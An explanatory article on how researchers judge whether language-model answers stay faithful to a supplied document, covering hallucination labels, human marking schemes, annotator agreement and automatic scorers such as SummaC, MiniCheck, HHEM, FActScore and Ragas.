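# Measuring whether a language model's answers stay faithful to a source document

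## What it means for an answer to be faithful to a document

Many people now upload a contract, research paper or company report to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask questions about it. An answer is *faithful* to the document, or *grounded* in it, when the document supports every factual claim in the answer. A claim that the document contradicts or does not support is a *hallucination*. Evaluators check whether the answer matches the document, whether it contains invented content and, when the document lacks the information requested, whether the answer states this.

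"Support" needs a definition because a good answer rarely copies the document word for word. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, an encyclopedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age at the release, but a hearer would still accept that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out, because his age follows from the two dates. Researchers call this relation *entailment*, which means that anyone who accepts the first text should accept the second.

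The test does not always give a clear result. Rashkin and colleagues describe a hard case in which the source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films and the answer adds them up to 558 minutes for the trilogy. Only a reader who already knows that those three films make up the trilogy will agree that the source supports the total. Rashkin and colleagues also point out that a reply such as "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until someone works out from the conversation who "he" is and what date the reply refers to.

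### A worked example

In this made-up example, the document reads: "We enrolled 120 adults with insomnia. After eight weeks the treatment group slept 34 minutes longer per night than the control group. Two participants withdrew." A user asks for a summary, and the model replies: "The trial enrolled 120 adults. The treatment group slept 43 minutes longer. The drug is approved in Europe. Two participants withdrew because of side effects."

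| Claim in the answer | What the document contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 120 adults | The same number | Supported |
| The treatment group slept 43 minutes longer | A difference of 34 minutes | Contradicted |
| The drug is approved in Europe | Nothing about approval | Unsupported |
| Two participants withdrew | The same number | Supported |
| They withdrew because of side effects | No reason for the withdrawals | Unsupported |

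A *contradicted claim* conflicts with the document. An *unsupported claim* is one the document neither states nor implies, even if it is true. The answer has four sentences but five claims, because its last sentence joins a supported fact to an unsupported reason. A checker who labels whole sentences has to reject the supported fact along with the reason, so many evaluators first break an answer into single claims (*claim splitting*). The sentence about Europe also makes a smaller addition by referring to a drug, when the document mentions only a treatment, which could be a course of therapy.

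The two kinds of error take different amounts of work to confirm. One sentence of the document is enough to show that 43 minutes is wrong, but a checker has to read the whole document to show that it gives no reason for the withdrawals. That is easy when the document is three sentences long but slow when it runs to ninety pages.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried similar labels in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark of answers based on documents. Their instructions told a grading model to sort sentences into supported, unsupported and contradictory, with a fourth label for sentences that need no support, such as a greeting. Their example is a text in which apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Bananas are green" contradicts the text, while "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. In a stricter version of the instructions, the grading model labels any sentence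 unsupported if there is no straightforward evidence for or against it.

### Faithful and true

Faithfulness depends on how an answer relates to a document, and truth on how it relates to the world, so an answer can be faithful but false, or true but unfaithful.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew the distinction between faithfulness and factuality while studying one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London but didn't mention the year of the election. One model's summary gave the year as 2016, which was correct but not supported by the article. An answer can also be faithful but false. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gave models a fabricated passage about the magnetic properties of wood and asked why a tree branch floats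 on water. The answer faithful to that passage is that wood is magnetic, which is false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar conflict, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town. If a model is asked where the document says they took place and answers Paris, the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Olympics were in Paris.

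The same applies to the insomnia trial. If the report contained a typing error and the real difference was 43 minutes, the model's figure would be true but would still contradict the document.

There are still practical reasons to judge an answer against the document. Someone asking about a contract usually wants that contract's terms rather than the terms typical of such contracts. A checker can also judge faithfulness from the document alone, whereas judging truth requires an outside authority, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. However, a high faithfulness score gives no assurance about the source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to a separate check, since even a perfectly faithful summary of a bad medical study is unreliable medical guidance. Researchers also disagree about whether a true and harmless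 addition, such as the year 2016, should count as an error.

How well a model recalls facts is a weak guide to how faithfully it will answer from a document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on answers grounded in a supplied document and on factual questions answered from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% with documents and 63.2% from memory. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did much better from memory, at 76.4%, but somewhat worse with documents, at 69.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro with documents, at 69.9%, but only 30.7% from memory.

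### Words with more than one meaning

Researchers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material in the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material from outside it. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and they count unsupported additions to a supplied text as intrinsic. The claim about approval in Europe is therefore extrinsic under the first definition and intrinsic under the second. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid this ambiguity.

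The term "factuality" is also ambiguous. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some authors measure it against the world and others against the source text, in which case it means the same as faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues call their main result a "factuality score", although it measures only agreement with the document.

"Consistency" also has two senses. It often means agreement between an answer and its source, which is the same as faithfulness. It can also mean agreement between repeated answers to the same question. Models usually choose each next word partly at random, so a second attempt may differ from the first. Some variation remains even when the tester turns the random choice off. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran one model at that setting on two servers with the same hardware and got invented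 answers to 24.0% of trick questions on one and 21.6% on the other. Neither kind of consistency guarantees the other. A model that answers "43 minutes" every time is repeatable, but it is still unfaithful if the document gives a different figure. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold, 2026), a test of research tools, scores agreement with the source paper and reproducibility separately.

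### Questions the document cannot answer

Suppose the user of the insomnia report now asks what dose was given. The document does not state a dose, so the question is *unanswerable*, in a sense that depends only on the supplied text. The question may be sensible, and it would become answerable if the user attached a methods page that stated the dose. Ming and colleagues apply the same rule. One of their passages gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took public transport in 2015, but the question is which group was larger in 2009. The passage is on the right subject and has the right kind of figures, which makes a wrong answer easy to give.

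Three replies to the question about the dose are worth comparing:

- "The document does not give a dose." This is a *no-answer response*, and it is the faithful one.
- "10 mg." The model has guessed. The claim is unsupported and quite possibly false.
- "5 mg." Suppose that this is the correct dose, and that the model learned it in training from another publication about the trial. The claim is true and still unsupported.

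A user can't tell the guess from the recalled fact by reading the answers or the document. Some evaluators report a *fabrication rate*, the share of unanswerable questions to which a model gives a specific answer. This rate counts both doses, even though the model made up only one of them. A model could also reply that the document gives no dose but that other sources put it at 5 mg. Many users would prefer this reply, but whether it passes depends on the test's rules. Jacovi and colleagues instruct the model to stay within the document.

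The opposite error is *over-refusal*, a no-answer response to a question that the document answers. Suppose the document states how many participants withdrew from a trial, but when the user asks for the number, the model replies that the document does not contain it. The reply invents no facts about the trial, but the user does not get the number. A program that refused every question would have a fabrication rate of zero, so the rate means little unless the evaluator also reports how the model does on answerable questions.

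Finding facts and not inventing them are also partly separate skills. Roig tested models on synthetic documents. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the collection, and others were about details missing from a particular document, like the dose here. In one set of runs, two freely downloadable models, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 235B, had similar overall accuracy (92.2% and 89.3%), but their fabrication rates were 5.7% and 22.8%.

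### How the document reaches the model

A tool can give a model a document in two ways. It can place the whole text in the prompt, the input that the model processes before it replies. Or it can search the document for passages that seem relevant to the question and include only those, a method known as *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The two methods fail in different ways, and users often cannot tell which one a tool uses.

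Models do worse on longer prompts, even when the prompt contains the whole document. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). When they extended the range from 128,000 tokens to the full million, the overall score fell by 24.3% on average, with drops ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for the worst-affected model. Scores fell most on finding information and answering questions. Part of the drop came from missing text rather than poor reading, because the testers cut the middle out of any prompt that was too long for a model to accept.

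*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of length by padding short problems with irrelevant text. At 30,000 tokens, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could still recite 970 of 1,000 quiz problems exactly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Padding with blank space also hurt performance. In one problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the task was to find x3. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model worked out that x2 was 100, then responded that it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine the answer. This was an over-refusal, because the prompt contained every fact needed. The models in this study are old and mostly weak by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer models, though the ATLAS results show that they still have the problem.

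Models also fabricate more answers when prompts are longer. In Roig's tests, the best model fabricated answers to 1.2% of the trick questions at 32,000 tokens, and every model tested at 200,000 tokens did so on more than 10%. Only 11 of the 35 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, so the two figures cover different groups of models.

Retrieval keeps the prompt short. Typically the software cuts the document into passages, converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives the model the passages that match the question most closely. This can miss a necessary passage that doesn't resemble the question. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues measured this in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), using questions that require two to four facts from different news articles. The ten best-matching passages contained at least one of the needed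 facts for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

Models handle an incomplete set of passages in different ways. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) found that models tend to answer from irrelevant passages when they should acknowledge that the information is missing. Banerjee and colleagues found the reverse error in a test on research papers. Five recent models wrongly declined 24% to 40% of answerable questions when they worked from retrieved passages, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the full papers. These percentages are rough because the test had only 38 answerable questions. The difference didn't show in the combined scores because about a quarter of all the questions were unanswerable, and models that declined too often got credit for declining those.

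Retrieval also complicates the definition of faithfulness, since the model receives only passages from the document. Suppose the software passes on only the first two sentences of the insomnia report, and the user asks how many participants withdrew. If the model replies, "The text does not contain this information," it is right about the passages, even though the full report gives the number. An evaluator who tests the model alone would pass this answer, but one who tests the whole tool against the full report would record an over-refusal.

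## How people mark answers against a source

Evaluators check automatic faithfulness scores against human judgements, so the scores are only as trustworthy as those judgements. A marker (researchers usually say "annotator") reads the document and the answer, then labels anything in the answer that the document contradicts or does not support.

Studies differ most in the unit that markers label. The made-up answer about the insomnia trial has four sentences and five claims, three of them faulty. A marker who rates whole answers fails it. One who judges sentences passes one of four, or 25%, and one who judges single claims passes two of five, or 40%. A marker who highlights the exact words at fault marks "43 minutes", "approved in Europe" and "because of side effects", and leaves most of the text unmarked. All of these results are correct, but percentages from studies that use different units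 are not comparable.

### Rating the whole answer

Rashkin and colleagues built their "According to P, s" test into a marking scheme called *attributable to identified sources*. Markers work in two stages. First, they read the answer and any earlier conversation without the document, and decide whether they can understand everything in the answer. Then they see the document and decide, yes or no, whether it supports all the information in the answer. They don't see the document in the first stage because markers who can see it are more forgiving of a vague answer and fill in the gaps themselves.

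When people give one verdict on a whole answer, a single unsupported detail fails it. The verdict doesn't show where the error is, but people can catch errors this way that they would miss by marking each statement separately. Two statements may each have support in the document and still give a false account together, for example if the answer puts events in the wrong order or a pronoun refers to the wrong person.

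Nine full-time markers, trained for the task, tried the scheme on news summaries, conversational answers and descriptions of tables. Five of them judged each item, and the majority judgment counted. Of the understandable news summaries from three models, 87% to 99% passed, compared with only 54% of the highlights that journalists had written for such articles. An evaluator therefore can't assume that human-written text is faithful, or measure an answer's faithfulness by how closely it resembles human-written text.

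Other researchers have since adapted the scheme. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes two adaptations: AutoAIS, which replaces the markers with an entailment model, and AttrScore, which replaces the yes-or-no verdict with finer labels such as "contradictory" and "extrapolatory". It also argues that a verdict about a whole document is of little use to people. Someone who learns that a ninety-page report supports an answer still has to find the passage. The study instead checks whether each sentence of the source supports the answer.

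### Measuring agreement between markers

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two markers give the same label. This can mislead when most answers are good. If two markers each pass 90% of answers at random, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Many studies therefore report *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

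Here D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the markers had assigned the same mix of labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison between two kinds of text. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of markers agreed on 92% of table descriptions and 88% of replies in conversations about Wikipedia topics, but alpha, which corrects for chance, was lower for the table descriptions (0.74 against 0.79). About nine in ten table descriptions passed, so markers would often have agreed on them by chance. Alpha was lowest, at 0.69, for news summaries, which were longer than the other texts.

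### Marking sentences and exact words

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues had markers give each sentence of an answer one of four labels: supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supported and supplementary sentences count as faithful. Each answer in their collection, TRIVIA+, received up to six sets of labels.

An older collection, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), is the best known with word-level labels. It contains 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 tasks. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news, and described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews. Markers with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects highlighted each faulty stretch of text (a *span*) and sorted it by type (conflict with the source or baseless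 addition) and severity (evident or subtle). One answer gave the best time for ultrasound pictures as 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy when the passage gave 24 to 30, an evident conflict. Another response had "cooked onions" where the recipe called for onions, a subtle baseless addition.

Two people marked each response separately, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of spans. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. About 43% of the responses contained an error, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 51% of responses. By this rough calculation, 91.8% corresponds to an alpha of about 0.83.

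Marking individual words reveals patterns that a pass-or-fail mark would miss. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts with the source, especially in answers to questions, and errors in answers and news summaries tended to come near the end. Models also differed widely. GPT-4 made errors in 48 of 989 answers to questions, while the smallest Llama 2 model made errors in 510. These models date from 2023, but researchers still rely on the labels. According to *CORTEX* (2026), RAGTruth is the only public collection for retrieval-based answers with human labels fine enough to test detection word by word.

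### FaithBench

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark summaries on which error-detection programs disagreed, because researchers learn little from obvious errors that software already finds. The summaries came from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, where dozens of models summarise the same short passages. Some of the passages are tricky. For example, one mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure alongside James Taylor's album *Hourglass*, and GPT-4o wrongly wrote that the song appears on Taylor's album.

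Bao and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on summaries by ten models from eight families. Three were *detectors*, smaller models trained to score how well a source supports a text, and two were *judge models*, general language models prompted to grade the summary. They called a summary challenging if the checkers disagreed about it. They ranked passages by their number of challenging summaries and kept 115 that had at least seven out of ten. They then removed passages that contradicted themselves, contained stray captions or advertisements, or required knowledge of European sports that the markers lacked. That left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

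Markers highlighted suspect words and chose among three labels:

- *Questionable*: people may reasonably disagree about whether this is an error. A passage has a train running 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary has "almost 3 hours".
- *Benign*: the passage clearly does not contain this, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. "President Biden visited Japan today" becomes "Joe Biden was in Japan today".
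- *Unwanted*: a clear hallucination that is not benign. It may be contradicted ("I ate the pizza" becomes "I tossed away the pizza") or unsupported ("I ordered a pizza" becomes "The pizza is yummy").

The eleven markers were graduate students and machine learning engineers. Most specialised in detecting hallucinations, and about half had published on the subject. Two marked every summary, and a third marked most. Even so, alpha was as low as 0 in the first round, when they worked alone. They then discussed their disagreements, but did not have to change their marks. After the discussion, alpha reached 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It was 0.679 with benign as a third category, and 0.582 when the categories were unwanted, questionable, and everything else. Because the markers had conferred, these figures are higher than independent marking would give.

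Each summary is given the worst label it contains. The table shows the percentage of each model's summaries that contain an error, under three definitions of error.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
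| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| Command R | 68.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 85.3 |

These rates are high because of how the researchers chose the summaries, so they don't estimate how often the models err in ordinary use. Small gaps between models also mean little, because each model has only 75 summaries. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first column is a difference of three summaries. The models are now old, and FaithBench's labels have more lasting value than its rates. Even the best automatic checkers matched those labels only slightly better than chance.

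### Do true additions count as errors?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to seventh if benign ones count too. Benign hallucinations were the worst fault in 16 of its 75 summaries, compared with 6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Under the strict view, any addition is an error, even a true one. Niu and colleagues take this view because models often get detailed facts wrong when they draw on their own knowledge, which may be out of date. If a model writes that a restaurant accepts credit cards and the source doesn't mention payment, the claim may be true, but nothing in the source supports it. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Such terms vary between plans and change over time, so the answer should come from the company's current policy document.

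Bao and colleagues argue for leniency. Readers often value what a model adds from general knowledge or reasoning, and few would object if it added "Joe" before "Biden". Counting such additions the same as an invented dose gives a poor measure of harm and penalises models for making a text easier to follow.

Whether to count possibly true additions as errors can change results considerably. Niu and colleagues gave these additions an extra tag, which covers 13.5% of all the spans they marked but 29% of those in answers to questions. Evaluators who don't count such additions as errors can subtract the tagged spans.

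The problem with the lenient view is that someone has to decide which additions are harmless. In a preprint of FaithBench, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a passage that names the directors and writers of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film. A summary called it a film, and the markers labelled this addition benign. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020. A summary added that these were cases of "the disease", and the markers labelled this unwanted because the passage never mentions one. Yet most readers would recognise the early spread of COVID-19, so this addition looks as harmless as the first.

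The strict count is the better measure of faithfulness because markers don't have to know what is true or guess what readers will welcome, though it is a worse measure of harm. Evaluators who use separate labels can report both measures, as long as readers can see which one produced the headline figure.

### What scientists notice

Labels such as "contradicted" and "unsupported" apply to claims in an answer, so they can't record what the answer leaves out or whether it addresses the question. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied what scientists object to when they judge answers about their own papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine papers, and a retrieval system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, answered them. The team sorted the comments on these answers into 20 error patterns in seven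 categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to connect material within a text or across several papers, formatting problems and system failures.

Ten more scientists then tested the scheme. Each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers, commented freely on the answers, and then went through a list of 34 questions based on the scheme. All seven categories came up again in the free comments. Every scientist pointed out answers that were incomplete in some way, eight of the ten found answers that missed the main point of a paper, and eight found answers based on a misreading of the question.

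Some of these answers would pass a check of their individual claims. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received an account of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." People who wrote the paper also quickly spot an over-refusal. When one of the first two scientists asked what microphone architecture a project had developed, the system replied that the text did not explicitly state it, although the whole purpose of the paper was to explain that architecture. Subject knowledge also helps people catch invented terms. The system expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then explained the wrong physics in a way that a non-specialist might have believed.

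However, only one of the ten scientists noticed invented details in citations when commenting freely, while eight did when using the list, which included an item on them. Some of this increase may come from rereading the answers, because the scientists always used the list second. Even so, experts judging from memory and interest seem to need prompting to check routine details.

The scientists also disagreed about what makes a good answer. Some wanted full technical detail that others called wordy. All of them worked in science or engineering, and the researchers recruited the second group through NASA's internal networks. Mixtral is also far weaker than current models, so the study is better evidence of which errors to look for than of how often today's tools make them.

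### Cost, missed errors and expertise

Careful marking is slow. After gaining experience, the markers trained by Rashkin and colleagues averaged 73 seconds per conversational answer and 264 seconds per news summary. If five people mark each summary, that adds up to about 22 minutes of work. At the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid, marking one summary would cost about $9, and marking a set the size of FaithBench would cost nearly $7,000.

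Checking an answer against a long document takes more time, and Chen and colleagues warn that even careful markers may miss a subtle error when the source is long, so most researchers use short sources. The passages behind RAGTruth's questions average 243 words in total, and half of the passages in the original FaithBench pool have 184 words or fewer. TRIVIA+ includes sources of up to 94,000 characters, but its median is 2,800, about a page. Human marking therefore provides much less evidence about the long contracts and papers that people upload.

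Markers can agree closely and still miss errors, because two people who overlook the same error also agree. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers re-marked 408 RAGTruth responses, the number of faulty spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then re-marked a wider set of 2,675 responses and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels recorded. A language model picked out the 1,546 responses where its verdict differed from the old label, and two of the researchers reviewed those. They spot-checked 70 of the rest and found the old labels more than 98% accurate. The researchers were also building a detector, which they later tested against the new labels, so an independent re-marking would be stronger evidence. Still, when a detector is scored against the original labels, any real error it finds that the markers missed counts as a false alarm.

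Results also depend on who does the marking. Two of the researchers in the study by Rashkin and colleagues judged 50 news summaries and 50 conversational answers, discussing each one until they agreed. They were stricter than the trained markers, mostly where the wording was vague. For example, one answer said John Mayer created a charity, but the document's sentence about the creator gave only the surname. The markers accepted the answer, but the researchers rejected it because the surname alone left some doubt about whether this was the same person. Knowing the subject helped a scientist catch the wrong expansion of "BVI", but it can also make marking less accurate, because a marker who already knows who Mayer is may read into the document something it doesn't state.

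## How software scores an answer against a source

Human marking is too slow and expensive for large comparisons. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used software to score 6,500 short biographies written by 13 language models, and estimated that human marking would have cost $26,000.

Scoring programs differ in what they compare (words, sentences, claims or whole answers) and in how they combine the comparisons into one number. Depending on these choices, the made-up answer about the insomnia trial can score 0%, 25%, 40%, 50% or 80%, even if the software makes no mistakes.

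### Word overlap

The oldest methods count shared words. Some versions of ROUGE, a family of measures published in 2004 for evaluating summaries, count the single words or pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share. Another version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. These measures normally compare an answer with a reference answer written by a person, but they can also compare it with a source document.

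Word-overlap scores are bad at catching a changed number. "The treatment group slept 43 minutes longer" scores 86% because six of its seven words are in the document, and only the wrong number, 43, is missing. "Treated patients got over half an hour of extra sleep" is faithful but scores zero because it shares no words with the document. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) points out that word counts give every word the same weight. Adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" therefore reverses the meaning but barely changes the overlap.

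Researchers still use ROUGE to decide which answers are hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) describes a standard rule that labels an answer hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer is below 0.3. The score combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that are in the common series, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that are in it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

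Suppose the reference answer is "34 minutes". The wrong answer "43 minutes" shares one of its two words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5 and it passes. A correct answer that repeats the document's full 16-word sentence contains both reference words, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.125. This gives an F1 of 0.22, so the rule labels it a hallucination.

### Entailment models

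An entailment model is a small language model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. For each new pair, it outputs the probabilities that the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Because it learns from meaning as well as wording, it can in principle accept a paraphrase and reject a changed number.

Early attempts to check summaries this way did poorly because the models had learned from single sentences and researchers gave them whole documents. In one example from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. SummaC works in smaller steps:

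1. Split the source and the answer into sentences.
2. Use the entailment model to score every source sentence against every answer sentence.
3. For each answer sentence, keep the highest entailment score, which comes from the best-supporting source sentence.
4. Average these scores.

If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails answer sentence j, and the answer has N sentences, the score is:

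score = (1/N) × Σ_j max_i E(i, j)

In the same example, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. With a perfect entailment model, the insomnia answer would get scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 25%.

An evaluator could use the minimum sentence score instead of the average. Laban and colleagues chose the average because it matched human labels somewhat better, but averaging hides errors in long answers. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89, while the minimum is 0.04. With the minimum, though, a whole answer fails if the entailment model gives one faithful sentence a low score.

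A longer source also makes false support more likely, because adding source sentences can raise the highest score but never lower it. If each irrelevant sentence had an independent 1% chance of wrongly getting a high score, an invented claim would wrongly appear supported by a 90-sentence document about 60% of the time. To reduce this problem, Laban and colleagues also built a version that learns from the whole spread of scores for each answer sentence.

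Comparing single sentences also causes false alarms when an answer combines facts. "In a trial of 120 adults, the treatment group slept 34 minutes longer" is faithful to the insomnia report, but no single sentence of the report contains both numbers. AlignScore, a method from 2023, compares the answer with larger pieces of the source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each answer sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score per sentence and averages the results. The whole insomnia report fits into one chunk, so the combined sentence could pass. A claim that combines facts from pages 3 and 60 of a longer source would probably still score low, because no chunk would contain both.

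AlignScore remains in use. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) keeps the same steps but makes the chunks overlap, which helps when the evidence would otherwise be split between two chunks.

### Detectors trained to find unsupported claims

*MiniCheck* (2024) trained a small model to combine evidence from several sentences. The training data started with claims written by people, which a language model broke into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 then wrote two sentences that supported it only when read together, and built a document around them. Leaving out one of the two sentences produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. Training on both kinds of document taught the model to detect when part of the evidence was missing.

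In one of their examples, a speaker in an interview reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they consider beyond their control. The other speaker replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." According to a summary, experts disagree with the airlines. That is true for labour but not for weather, and the error is difficult to find because a checker has to connect several remarks.

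MiniCheck takes a document and a claim and outputs a score, normally between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means the document supports the claim. If there are several documents, MiniCheck uses the highest score. It would give the same label to a claim the document contradicts, such as "43 minutes", and one the document simply doesn't support, such as "approved in Europe".

Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), works in a similar way. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report more than 3.5 million downloads. It takes a source and a response and outputs a score from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). On its public leaderboard, Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5:

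hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / summaries produced

Vectara leaves refusals out of this calculation, so it also publishes an answer rate. If a model summarises 95 of 100 articles and 10 of the summaries score below 0.5, its hallucination rate is 10/95, or 10.5%, and its answer rate is 95%. Summaries that score 0.51 and 0.99 count the same, while one that scores 0.49 counts as a hallucination. The score also doesn't show which words caused a low score.

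Vectara has changed the detector. The leaderboard that Tamber and colleagues described in 2025 used HHEM-2.1-Open, a free version. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares the two versions, the leaderboard runs on the commercial HHEM-2.3, which handles longer sources better. A change in a model's published rate may therefore come from the detector rather than the model.

### Questions derived from the answer

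Another approach is to ask questions about the answer. If the answer is faithful, someone who reads only the answer and someone who reads only the source should give the same replies. QAGS, built by Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to summaries. It picks out names and noun phrases from a summary, writes questions that they answer, and keeps the 20 most probable questions. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the word overlap between the two replies, measured by F1 and averaged over all the questions.

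Here is how that could work for the insomnia answer, with one question per claim:

| Question | Reply from the answer | Reply from the document | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many adults enrolled? | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| How much longer did the treatment group sleep? | 43 minutes | 34 minutes | 0.5 |
| Where is the drug approved? | Europe | No reply possible | 0 |
| How many participants withdrew? | Two | Two | 1 |
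| Why did they withdraw? | Side effects | No reply possible | 0 |

The average is 50%. The wrong number gets half a point because both replies contain the word "minutes", so some of the weakness of word overlap remains. If the replies had to match exactly, the score would be 40%. The score also depends on which questions the software writes. If none of them covers why the participants withdrew, the software can't catch the invented reason.

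These methods are also slow. Laban and colleagues timed two of them at 23 and 34 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC.

Evaluators now also use generated questions to measure relevance. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write several questions that an answer would fit, then measures how closely these resemble the user's question. This could catch the reply that described the properties of diffractive optics when the scientist had asked how they are made, but it does not show whether the reply was faithful.

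### Splitting the answer into claims

Min and colleagues found that a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. FActScore therefore breaks an answer y into a list A of single facts and checks each one against a knowledge source, in their case Wikipedia:

f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / (number of facts in A)

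A model's overall score is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers, excluding refusals. The formula assumes that whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Treating all facts equally is questionable for medical or legal documents, where an invented dose does more harm than a wrong page number. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version that uses the same formula.

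Ragas applies the same fraction to retrieved passages. One prompt tells a language model to create one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. A second prompt gives it the passages and the statements and asks for a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each. If S is the set of statements and V is the set that the model judges supported, then:

faithfulness = |V| / |S|

Developers still use this score. *ragR* (2026), a package for the statistics language R, has a judge model calculate it along with scores for retrieval and relevance.

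Es and colleagues give the model all the retrieved text at once. The version in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) checks one document at a time because of limits on input length, so a claim that needs facts from two documents is likely to fail the check.

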